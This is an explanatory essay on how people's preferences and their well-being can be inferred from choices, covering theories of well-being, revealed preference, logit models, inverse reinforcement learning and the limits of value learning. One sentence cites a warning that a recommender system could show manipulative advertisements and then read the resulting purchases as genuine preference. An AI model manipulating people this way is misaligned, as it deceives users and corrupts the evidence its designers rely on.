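# Inferring what is good for people from what they choose, compared with inferring what they prefer

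## What is the difference between what people prefer and what is good for them?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A person's good, which philosophers call well-being and economists usually call welfare, is how well their life goes for them. Economists, governments and designers of AI systems use people's choices as evidence of both. The same choice is often evidence of both, since someone who buys the more expensive coffee presumably prefers it and is presumably better off for having it. But people also smoke while wishing they didn't, and refuse medical treatment because they misunderstand it. How far a person's preferences can differ from their good depends on what it means for a life to go well, which philosophers have never agreed on.

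An employer offers a worker paid overtime on the same evening as a free class at a nearby college, and the worker takes the overtime. The choice is fairly direct evidence that the worker prefers the overtime, although fear of annoying the manager might also explain it. Judging whether the overtime is better for the worker requires more evidence. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) points out that wealth is valuable only as a means to something else, so the pay is good for the worker only if it brings something that is good in itself. To compare the two options, an observer has to know how the money and the class would each affect this worker's life, and what makes any life go well.

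### Preference and choice

A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference always belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. It also always compares things, whereas "good" can describe one thing alone.

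People ordinarily think of a preference as a state of mind that may or may not lead to a choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, but they still infer preferences from behaviour. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer attributes to a person because it fits the person's choices. A formal theory specifies when a set of choices fits at least one such ranking.

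The word "prefer" has two ordinary senses, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates with an example. Jill has promised her husband to stay sober, so she drinks water with her dinner. We can naturally say either that she prefers wine but drinks water because of her promise, or that, given her promise, she prefers water. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo calls the preference for water behavioural, because it reflects everything that moved her, and the preference for wine genuine, because it reflects only what attracts or repels her. Behavioural preference matches choice by definition, but people often choose things they do not genuinely prefer, such as going to the dentist or getting up for early meetings. A worker who takes overtime instead of going to a class, out of loyalty to short-staffed colleagues, may behaviourally prefer the shift and genuinely prefer the class.

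Fanciullo thinks that only genuine preference is closely connected with welfare, and that choices are too weak a guide to welfare to count even as evidence of it. Fanciullo qualifies the first claim by noting that someone drawn to an addictive drug may gain at the moment of getting it and lose later. The second is a strong claim. People often act on what attracts them, and choices that sometimes mislead can still be evidence.

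An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, describes it as what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation with "full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". The worker may not know that the class leads to a qualification, or may have misread the overtime rate, and might choose differently with the correct information. These corrected preferences are hard to work out from the preferences a person has now.

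### Well-being

In everyday use, "well-being" suggests health. Philosophers use the word more broadly to mean whatever is good for a person in itself, and not just as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* emphasizes the words "good for". A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the giver.

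People prefer things for reasons other than their own welfare. They care about their children, strangers, justice and keeping their word, and these concerns affect their choices. If a worker takes overtime to pay a sister's rent, the choice may be admirable and still leave the worker worse off. For this reason, the entry on preferences concludes that no single notion of preference can be strongly linked to both choice and welfare. What people choose and what is good for them can differ even when they are informed and rational.

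An objective good is something that makes a person's life go better whether or not the person wants it. Health, knowledge and friendship are the usual candidates. Theories of well-being disagree about whether any such goods exist.

### Three families of theories

The usual classification of these theories comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues in part against it, and many earlier philosophers distinguished only between hedonists and their opponents, until desire theories became a serious alternative in the later nineteenth century. The classification is still useful here because each family of theories gives a different account of how people's preferences relate to what is good for them.

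**Hedonism** holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could be worth more than any amount of animal pleasure. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they most value, for life, without their knowing they are plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can answer that pleasure comes most reliably to people who do not aim at it, so valuing activities for their own sake is a useful habit but doesn't prove that the activities have value apart from pleasure. On a hedonist view, what people prefer differs from what is good for them whenever they prefer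 the less pleasant option. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and a plain hedonist must count the torment as the worse state for him. Parfit, who takes the case from James Griffin, also describes a "preference-hedonism" that ranks experiences by which of them the person prefers, and on that version the torment was better for Freud. A hedonist would ask which evening brings the worker more enjoyment over a whole life, and the worker could easily guess wrong.

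**Desire theories** hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. These theories owe much of their influence to economics. Economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences because choices can be recorded, while pleasure is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. On the simplest desire theory, what is best for people is whatever they now most want, so there is almost no gap between what they prefer and what is good for them. If the worker wants the overtime more than the class, the overtime is better for the worker, and an observer who knows the worker's preference also knows which option is better.

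Hardly anyone defends the theory in that form, because of several awkward cases. An adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger at that moment. He would be better off putting it down, so the theory should count desires over a whole life. But adding up satisfied desires gives the wrong result in a case of Parfit's. Someone offers to addict you to a drug that you will crave every morning and always have plenty of, but that brings neither pleasure nor pain. You would gain many strong desires that are promptly satisfied, and it is hard to see what else you would gain. Parfit's remedy is to count global preferences, which concern all or part of a life taken as a whole. Most people would prefer on the whole not to be addicts. But global preferences can also be a poor guide, as in the case of an orphan who has trained as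 a monk since early childhood. He turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, though he has no conception of either. His global preference is clear, but it seems to reveal little about what would be best for him.

According to the informed-desire theory, the best life for a person is the one they would want if they knew all the non-evaluative facts. On this theory, what people prefer can differ from what is good for them, but only because they are ignorant or mistaken. For example, a worker who chooses overtime over a class may be making the worse choice if they don't know where the class could lead. Once a person knows the facts, the life they most want is the best one for them, however odd it is. John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be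 the best life for her. Others think the case refutes the theory. Henry Sidgwick, who stated an informed-desire account in the nineteenth century, went on to reject it in favour of what a person would desire if their desires were "in harmony with reason".

Suppose the worker has no wish to take the class but would want to if fully informed. Sending the worker to the class would fulfil no desire that anybody has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being, a theory that still counts this as a benefit is really an objective list theory that uses desires to discover what is on the list. Much of the talk of informed preference in economics and AI is ambiguous about whether a person's informed preference makes something good for them or is only a sign that it is.

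**Objective list theories** hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. The bad things include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. Some theorists offer only a list, while perfectionists, following Aristotle, add that the items are good for people because they perfect human nature. Knowledge, for example, belongs on the list if acquiring it is part of human nature. On either version, what people prefer can differ greatly from what is good for them. The class might be better for a worker than the overtime, even if the worker knows everything about the class, finds the subject dull and would take the overtime again next week.

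Many people find this élitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, which says that the goods on the list benefit people only when people also enjoy or want them. This again narrows the gap between what people prefer and what is good for them. A theorist can also put autonomy on the list, so that running one's own life is itself one of the goods. A third reply accepts the charge but denies that anything follows for policy, because a theory of what is good for people does not by itself give anyone permission to impose it on them. For example, one could hold that the class is better for the worker but that nobody may interfere with the worker's decision.

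The objective list theory and the desire theory differ in their order of explanation. Both can hold that it is bad to be deceived, but a desire theorist thinks it is bad because people do not want it, while a list theorist thinks people do not want it because it is bad. The two could agree about every actual case, if everyone who knew the facts wanted exactly what was good for them. An objective list therefore allows a wide gap between what people prefer and what is good for them, but does not guarantee one. It also changes what an observer has to know. Parfit notes that the desire theories he discusses, and preference-hedonism, appeal only to what people do or would prefer given the non-evaluative facts, whereas a list theory appeals directly to facts about value. A list theorist cannot learn that knowledge is good for the worker from any amount of information about what the worker wants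 or would want. That has to come from reflective judgement about what is worth having, although the other theories also rest on such judgement in holding that pleasure or the fulfilment of desire is what is good for people.

### Who needs which answer

Governments need to know both what people prefer and what is good for them. *The Green Book* (2026), which British government departments must follow when they appraise significant public spending, says that the social value of a proposal covers all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. To measure it, analysts start from market prices. Where something has no price, they can infer one from behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near green space, or how much time and money they spend on reaching a park with free entry. These methods measure preferences, so analysts rely heavily on what people prefer when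 they estimate wellbeing. The guidance also warns that a product may be worse for consumers' wellbeing than they realise, in which case its price misstates its value. It allows a different method that uses statistical links between people's circumstances and their reported satisfaction with life.

Designers of software that recommends videos or articles can predict what a user will pick with a good model of preferences, or just of clicks, but to make users better off they also need some view of what is good for them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might be built to do for a person, including what the person's behaviour reveals they prefer, what they would want if they were rational and informed, and what is objectively best for them. He doubts that revealed preferences deserve much authority, because people choose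 things that harm them through ignorance or addiction, or because they give the future too little weight. People also have preferences about how others should live. And as the economist Amartya Sen observed, people who have known little but deprivation may come to accept it and want less than they otherwise would.

Gabriel concedes that nobody can observe a person's interests directly, but thinks that disagreement about them is fairly narrow, since most people accept that health, security, education and social relationships are part of a good life. That is plausible, but it does not help much with the worker, who has to give up some of one good to get more of another. Two people who accept the same list could still disagree about which evening was better spent.

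AI assistants raise this concern more directly than systems that recommend videos, because they plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) foresee people turning to assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals. An assistant that has observed the worker accept every shift on offer could book the next one automatically. It could also mention the class, but its designers would have to decide on what grounds it should do so.

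In 2023 the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Ava Thomas Wright argued that inferring what is good for people from what they choose is less secure than inferring what they prefer. Whether they are right, and how large the difference is, depends on what each inference has to assume and how well each has worked in practice.

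## What does it take to infer a preference from a choice?

To infer a preference from a choice, an observer has to assume that the person took the option they ranked highest among those available. A single choice cannot contradict that assumption, because some ranking always fits the choice, but two or more choices together can. The theory of revealed preference specifies when they do.

### Choices that fit a ranking

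Suppose a shopper buys only bread and apples. Economists write a purchase as a bundle x, such as (3,1) for three loaves and one apple, and the two prices as p, so the bundle costs p·x. A shopper who buys x₁ when x₂ would have cost no more reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, the same shopper never reveals the opposite preference at other prices, and so buys x₂ only when x₁ costs more. In symbols, if the shopper buys x₁ at prices p₁ and a different bundle x₂ at prices p₂, and p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂.

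Suppose a shopper buys two goods. At prices (2,1), the shopper buys the bundle (3,1) for 7, when (1,3) would have cost 5. Later, at prices (1,2), the shopper buys (1,3) for 7, when (3,1) would have cost 5. Each time, the shopper turned down the other bundle although it was cheaper. If the shopper always prefers more to less, no stable ranking of the bundles fits both purchases. If the shopper instead buys (1,3) at prices (2,1) and (3,1) at prices (1,2), each purchase costs 5 and the other bundle would have cost 7. These purchases don't conflict, but most of the information about the shopper's preferences is lost, since the shopper may have bought each bundle only because the other cost too much.

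With more than two bundles, a conflict can run through a chain of purchases. The generalised axiom rules out such conflicts. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, the shopper must not have bought xⱼ when xᵢ was strictly cheaper, so pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ. Unlike the weak axiom, the generalised axiom allows a shopper who is indifferent between two bundles to buy either at the same prices.

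In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget. A utility function gives higher numbers to bundles the shopper ranks higher. Afriat's theorem also provides a way to find one. The purchases pass if there are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases,

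uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Here uᵢ is the utility of bundle i and λⱼ is the worth of an extra unit of money at purchase j. For the shopper's original purchases, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. After the swap, the right-hand sides become +2λ₁ and +2λ₂. If both λs are 1, the inequalities hold when the bundles have equal utility, and also when either bundle's utility is 1 higher than the other's. These purchases are therefore consistent with every ranking of the two bundles.

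Passing the test can mean very little. If a shopper's income rises so fast that each budget contains the one before, every pattern of spending will pass. In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), Sen pointed out that economists can observe only a small fraction of the choices the axioms cover. He thought economists trust the axioms because they find them plausible as claims about preference, the mental notion Samuelson had hoped to do without.

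### Choices that vary

People often choose differently on different days from the same options. Economists usually handle this with a random-utility model, which Daniel McFadden developed for choices between separate options in 1973. The utility of an option a is v(a) + ε(a), where v(a) is a stable part that the observer wants to estimate and ε(a) is a part that changes from one occasion to the next. If the changing parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing a is

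P(a) = exp(v(a)/σ) / Σ exp(v(b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all the options b and σ measures how much the changing part varies. This is the logit formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to run it backwards. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference between their stable values, measured in units of σ.

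Suppose the worker chooses between the overtime and the class on many evenings. At £60 a shift, the worker takes the overtime on 80 evenings out of 100 and the class on 20. The natural logarithm of 80/20 is 1.39, so the overtime is worth 1.39 units more than the class. At £40 a shift, the worker picks each equally often, so the two are worth the same. If value rises in proportion to pay, an extra £20 is worth 1.39 units and one unit is worth about £14.40. The choices reveal the size of a unit only in pounds, because the worker would behave in the same way if σ and both values were twice as large.

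An observer can interpret the 20 evenings at the class in two ways. Economists usually suppose that the worker chose the better option every time, for reasons the observer could not see, such as a sore back. Some computer scientists use nearly the same formula but suppose that the worker sometimes chose the worse option by mistake. The observer cannot tell from the frequencies alone which interpretation is right. The formula also assumes that the unseen reasons on one evening are unrelated to those on other evenings, which would be false if the worker's back hurt all winter. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions restrictive and explain that economists adopt them largely to make the calculations manageable.

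### Inferring a goal from a course of action

Many actions matter mainly because of what they lead to. A driver probably turns left at a junction to get somewhere, not because they like left turns. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring the goal behind a sequence of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and a machine learns by trial and error how to get as much of it as possible. For a task like cleaning a table, nobody knows exactly what reward to specify, so the inverse method starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

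Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods for inferring a person's rewards from how they act. They describe the person's situation as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The observer knows the person's policy, assumes it is the best one possible, and knows everything else except the reward R for being in each state.

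The calculation begins with how good each state is for someone who follows the observed policy. If P₁ is the table of probabilities for moving between states under that policy, these values are (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, the total of all present and future discounted rewards. The policy is best if no other action would lead, on average, to more valuable states. For every alternative action a, with its own table Pₐ, this requires

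(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Many rewards satisfy this condition. One is a reward of zero everywhere, since every action is then equally good. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell therefore added rules for picking one reward from the set. They maximised the gap between the observed action and the next best one, limited the size of the rewards, and subtracted a penalty that favours small rewards in few states. Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the answer efficiently.

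Suppose someone can go to either the kitchen or the garden every hour, and always goes to the garden. This choice is optimal as long as the garden's reward is at least as large as the kitchen's. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty on large rewards is small, Ng and Russell's rules give the garden 1 and the kitchen −1. With a large enough penalty, they give both rooms zero. The person's movements are the same in both cases, so the specific numbers come from the rules for picking a reward, and the kitchen's −1 is not evidence that the person loathes it.

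Usually an observer has only a sample of someone's journeys and doesn't know what they would do in every state. Ng and Russell's method for this case describes each state by a few features, such as a car's speed, and estimates the weight the person gives each feature. It starts with a randomly generated policy and finds the weights that make the person's journeys score as far above that policy as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies being compared with the person's journeys, and repeats.

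This rule assumes that the person's behaviour is clearly better than every alternative, but people are inconsistent and care about things that the chosen features leave out. Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced it with a rule that picks the most random policy that matches the features of the observed journeys. This gives the logit formula again, except that the value of an action now includes the value of everything it leads to. Economists had been using almost the same model since the 1980s to study decisions over time. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The estimates improved the quality of its routes worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

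### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even unlimited data on a person who chooses according to this model would leave the reward partly unknown. Imagine a deposit that the person receives on entering a state and pays back, with interest, on leaving it. The two payments cancel, so the deposit changes the reward for each action without changing which course of action is best. Formally, for any function h of the state, the person behaves in the same way under the reward r(s,a) as under

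r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s is the present state, a the action, and E[h(s′)] the average of h over the states that may come next. Researchers call this change potential shaping. Two works from 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), give proofs that these are the only changes a fixed environment can hide, apart from changes to rewards for things the person never does.

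The ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. When the environment changes, terms in the reward that used to cancel out may no longer do so, and two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can give different forecasts. Justin Fu and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simulated four-legged robot, disabling two of its legs after training. A robot trained by a method that ties the reward to the original conditions failed completely, while one trained on a separately extracted reward developed a new way of crawling.

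Extra information can remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the same person in two environments that differ enough, or under two different discount factors. Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. For example, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read serial fiction online, set the reward for giving up the story at zero, and measured the other rewards relative to that. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can match past behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what people want. Without further information, a designer has to decide how to act when more than one reward fits the behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) describes methods that pick one of these rewards arbitrarily, guard against the worst of them,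 or average over them.

### What the observer has to assume

All of these methods require assumptions beyond the choices themselves, most importantly about people's beliefs. Hausman's example is Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. An observer who ignored the mistake would conclude that Romeo preferred death to a life with Juliet. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer who knows people's goals can instead infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and used the direction of their serves to infer how they think each serve affects their chances. But choices alone do not reveal both goals and beliefs, because different combinations of the two can lead to the same choices.

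The observer also needs to know **the options as the person saw them**. A worker who never noticed the advertisement for a class did not turn the class down. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the options, but a shop's records show only what a customer bought. They leave out the alternatives the customer had in mind, which may have included a meal out or saving the money.

Inferring a preference from several choices requires that the person's tastes stay the same across them. The shopper who bought (3,1) and then (1,3) may have started to like bread less in between, which isn't irrational. The problem is worse when the observer influences the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products.

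Finally, the observer needs **a model of error**, which states how often and in what way people fail to choose what they prefer. The logit formula treats mistakes as random, with large ones rarer than small ones. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, and an observer who assumes only random error will conclude that they wanted the result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the relationship between people's preferences and behaviour is very complex, so any simple model will be wrong to some degree. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a calculation that uses a wrong model still produces a definite reward, but not necessarily the one the person was pursuing.

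Even if all four premises hold, the inferred ranking may not reflect what attracts the person. Sen's 1973 article uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who each want the shortest sentence might still stay silent because they follow a moral code. They would then act as if each had a preference for the other's welfare, though neither does. An observer would therefore infer their behavioural preferences but not their genuine ones, as distinguished earlier.

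### Separating goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and the model of error from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because the planner can be one that produces π no matter what reward it receives.

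Suppose the worker takes the overtime every time. The natural explanation is that the worker wants the money and is fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour equally well:

- The worker wants nothing at all, and the planner simply produces this behaviour.
- The worker is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, for its own sake.
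- The worker wants to avoid doing exactly those things, and is perfectly irrational, always picking the worst action available.

Any explanation of the worker's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well, with both the reward and the planner (the method of pursuing the reward) reversed. If the behaviour fits a worker who wants money and makes a few typical mistakes, it also fits one who hates money and tries to avoid it in a way that nearly always fails. Watching the worker in more situations does not help, because each explanation can cover all of them. A machine that tried to serve the worker without knowing which explanation was true could do very badly. Whatever it did, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

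The natural explanation of a person's choices may not be the simplest, though most people respond that it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits must be able to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The degenerate explanations add only a few instructions to that program, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation also has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's errors would have to include details like these. The mirror image of an explanation is about as short as the original,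 since it adds only two minus signs.

The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the natural explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with examples. But the result for mirror images doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Counting the program's running time doesn't help either, because the explanation on which the worker wants nothing runs as fast as the behaviour itself.

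People can often work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because what the worker wants is a fact about the worker, even if behaviour is not enough to establish it, and "people usually get what they want in easy, familiar choices" is a claim about psychology that could be true or false. However, deciding what counts as a mistake requires a standard of good reasoning, so inferring preferences is not entirely free of norms.

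One reply is to use evidence besides the choice itself. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who bets on a strong hand against Bob. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has a stronger one. Her bet fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect her decision process might see which estimate she used, but would first have to know what the parts of that process represented. What Alice says about her goals would also help, as long as the listener assumes that she is sincere and understands her own goals.

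Another reply is to assume a little about how people choose and learn the rest from their choices. Owain Evans and colleagues specified a few possible biases, such as overvaluing the immediate future, and inferred a person's bias and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann also welcome an approach that begins with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. These methods can work when the starting assumptions are about right. The identification results of Cao and colleagues, and those published in 2026, also assume in advance how people turn goals into actions. They show how much an observer can learn under that assumption, so they do not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

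### Testing on unseen choices

Researchers test an inferred preference by using it to predict choices they did not use to fit the model. After the swap, the shopper bought (1,3) at prices (2,1) and (3,1) at prices (1,2). If both prices are now 1 and the shopper has 4 to spend, buying four loaves and no apples would conflict with the earlier purchase of (3,1), because four loaves at prices (1,2) would have cost only 4 of the 5 that the shopper spent. By the same reasoning, the generalised axiom rules out any purchase with more than three loaves or fewer than one. It allows everything in between, so the forecast is unlikely to be wrong but is imprecise.

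The logit model's stronger assumptions allow a more precise forecast. If a shift pays £50, halfway between the two rates observed so far, the logarithm of the odds that the worker takes it should be half of 1.39. That makes the odds 2 to 1, so the worker should take the overtime on about 67 evenings out of 100. If the worker takes it on 90, something in the model is wrong, but the result would not show whether the problem is the estimated values, the assumption about pay or the model of error.

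Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had held back. But these were the same sort of drivers in the same city, and a model can pass that kind of test by capturing habits. Predicting behaviour in changed conditions is harder, and it is often the reason for inferring preferences. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars and used them to forecast the effects of lower taxes. Denmark had hardly ever tried lower taxes, and only a real reform could fully test the forecast.

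Predicting a person's choices correctly also cannot rule out the opposite preference. A worker who wants money and a worker who hates it but nearly always fails to avoid it will make the same choice at £50, and at every other rate of pay. A successful forecast therefore supports a goal only in combination with a model of the person's errors, and the observer needs some other reason to trust that model before concluding what the person wants.

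## Why would a choice be evidence of what is good for the chooser?

An observer who has worked out what someone prefers still needs a reason to think the preferred option is better for that person. The simplest desire theory provides that reason directly, but other theories of well-being require a further argument. Philosophers have offered several such arguments since the fourth century BC, and most rely in part on the claim that people are fairly good at finding what benefits them.

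### What all things aim at

Aristotle reports in Book X, chapter 2, of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the Greek mathematician Eudoxus of Cnidus argued that pleasure is the good. Eudoxus saw that all creatures, rational and irrational, pursue pleasure. He held that whatever is worth choosing is good and whatever is most worth choosing is best. He concluded that if all creatures move towards the same thing, it must be best for all of them, because each creature finds its own good just as it finds its own food.

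The argument relies mainly on a comparison with food. A calf can find grass without knowing anything about nutrition, and a species whose appetites usually led it away from nourishment would die out. What an animal chooses to eat is therefore decent evidence of what nourishes it, at least in the surroundings its species is used to, but the evidence is worse in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, rats will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which doesn't nourish them.

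Some of Eudoxus's opponents denied that a thing must be good because everything aims at it. Aristotle calls this nonsense, because he thinks that what everyone believes is true and that anyone who rejects it will struggle to find anything more convincing. He says the objection would have some merit if only unintelligent creatures wanted pleasure, but intelligent ones want it too. He still does not accept that pleasure is *the* good. As Plato had pointed out, a pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it, so pleasure cannot be all that matters. He adds that people believed Eudoxus mainly because he was unusually temperate and did not seem to be arguing for his own indulgence.

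Even if the argument works, it covers only things that everyone seeks. We might conclude from it that enjoyment is good for the worker choosing between the overtime and the class, but not which evening would be better, because people differ about that.

### Judges who know both

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore replied in 1903 that the parallel fails because "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring, and people desire plenty of things that are not worth desiring. This reply is decisive if Mill was offering a strict proof, but he had already said that nobody can strictly prove what is ultimately good, and he called desire "evidence". Desire can be evidence even if it is sometimes mistaken, just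 as we have to rely on eyesight to find out what is visible even though people can be wrong about what they see.

If desire is the only evidence, we can show that a desire is mistaken only by appealing to other desires. Mill does this earlier in the book, in his test for ranking two pleasures. One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to. These judges must be equally able to appreciate both pleasures, and if they disagree, the majority decides. If they would not give up the preferred pleasure for any quantity of the other, even knowing that the preferred one brings more discontent, it is superior in quality. This is why Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, even if the fool disagrees, because the fool knows only his own side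 of the question.

To apply the test to the worker, an observer would find people who have both worked a lot of overtime and taken evening classes, and ask which they would rather have. Their answers could be better evidence than the guess of a worker who has never tried a class. But people who have finished a class probably liked classes more than most to begin with, so what suits them may not suit this worker.

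Mill also has trouble with people who know both kinds of pleasure and choose the lower. He answers that some are weak-willed and others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures because their work or company gave them no chance to use it. This is believable of someone who gave up reading after years of long shifts. But if Mill disqualifies every judge who chooses the lower pleasure, the remaining judges will always favor the higher one. He would need another way to tell who has lost the capacity.

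### Choosing what seems good

Many philosophers since Plato have held that people only want, or only intentionally do, what seems good to them in some respect, a thesis known as "the guise of the good". In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says they want a saucer of mud. If they insisted that they wanted it for nothing and saw nothing good about it, we would not understand them. If Anscombe is right, every choice is evidence of what seems good to the chooser. The worker who takes the overtime, for example, shows that something about it seems good to them.

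David Velleman disagreed in "The Guise of the Good" (1992). Defenders of the thesis say that desiring something means regarding it as good, just as believing something means regarding it as true. Velleman replies that people also regard a claim as true, in a way, when they merely assume or imagine it. Belief is different because it aims to get the truth right. Someone who desires an outcome regards it as something to be brought about, but this would amount to judging it good only if desire aimed to get the good right, and Velleman thinks it does not. One of his examples is Milton's Satan, who declares "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe had suggested that Satan still sees something good in evil, namely the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman finds this Satan too tame, since he would still be trying to do what is worth doing. People in despair may also do something because it is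 bad.

Few people take overtime out of despair, so Velleman's objection doesn't apply to most everyday choices. A more serious limitation for an observer is that the thesis concerns how things seem to the worker. Overtime may seem good to a worker who has misread the rate of pay or wants to help a sister with her rent, without being good for that worker. To infer from the choice that the overtime is good for the worker, the observer must also assume that the worker was thinking of their own benefit and was right about it.

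### The evidential account

Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson made these additions explicit. Cost-benefit analysis measures welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied, and measures preferences by what people are willing to pay. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and McPherson accept that this looks like a mistake, because preferences can be unselfish or rest on false beliefs, and they conclude that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences. But they think economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare, much as a doctor uses a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever.

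The account applies only in certain circumstances. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out what has to be true of people for their choices to be evidence of what is good for them:

- They have true beliefs about the options open to them. Someone who drinks wine without knowing that it contains arsenic has not shown that arsenic is good for them.
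- They are competent at evaluating what is good for them. A person in a state of emotional collapse may know exactly what the options are and still misjudge their value.
- Their choice aims at their own well-being. A hungry person who gives a sandwich to a starving stranger knows perfectly well that going hungry is not in their interest.

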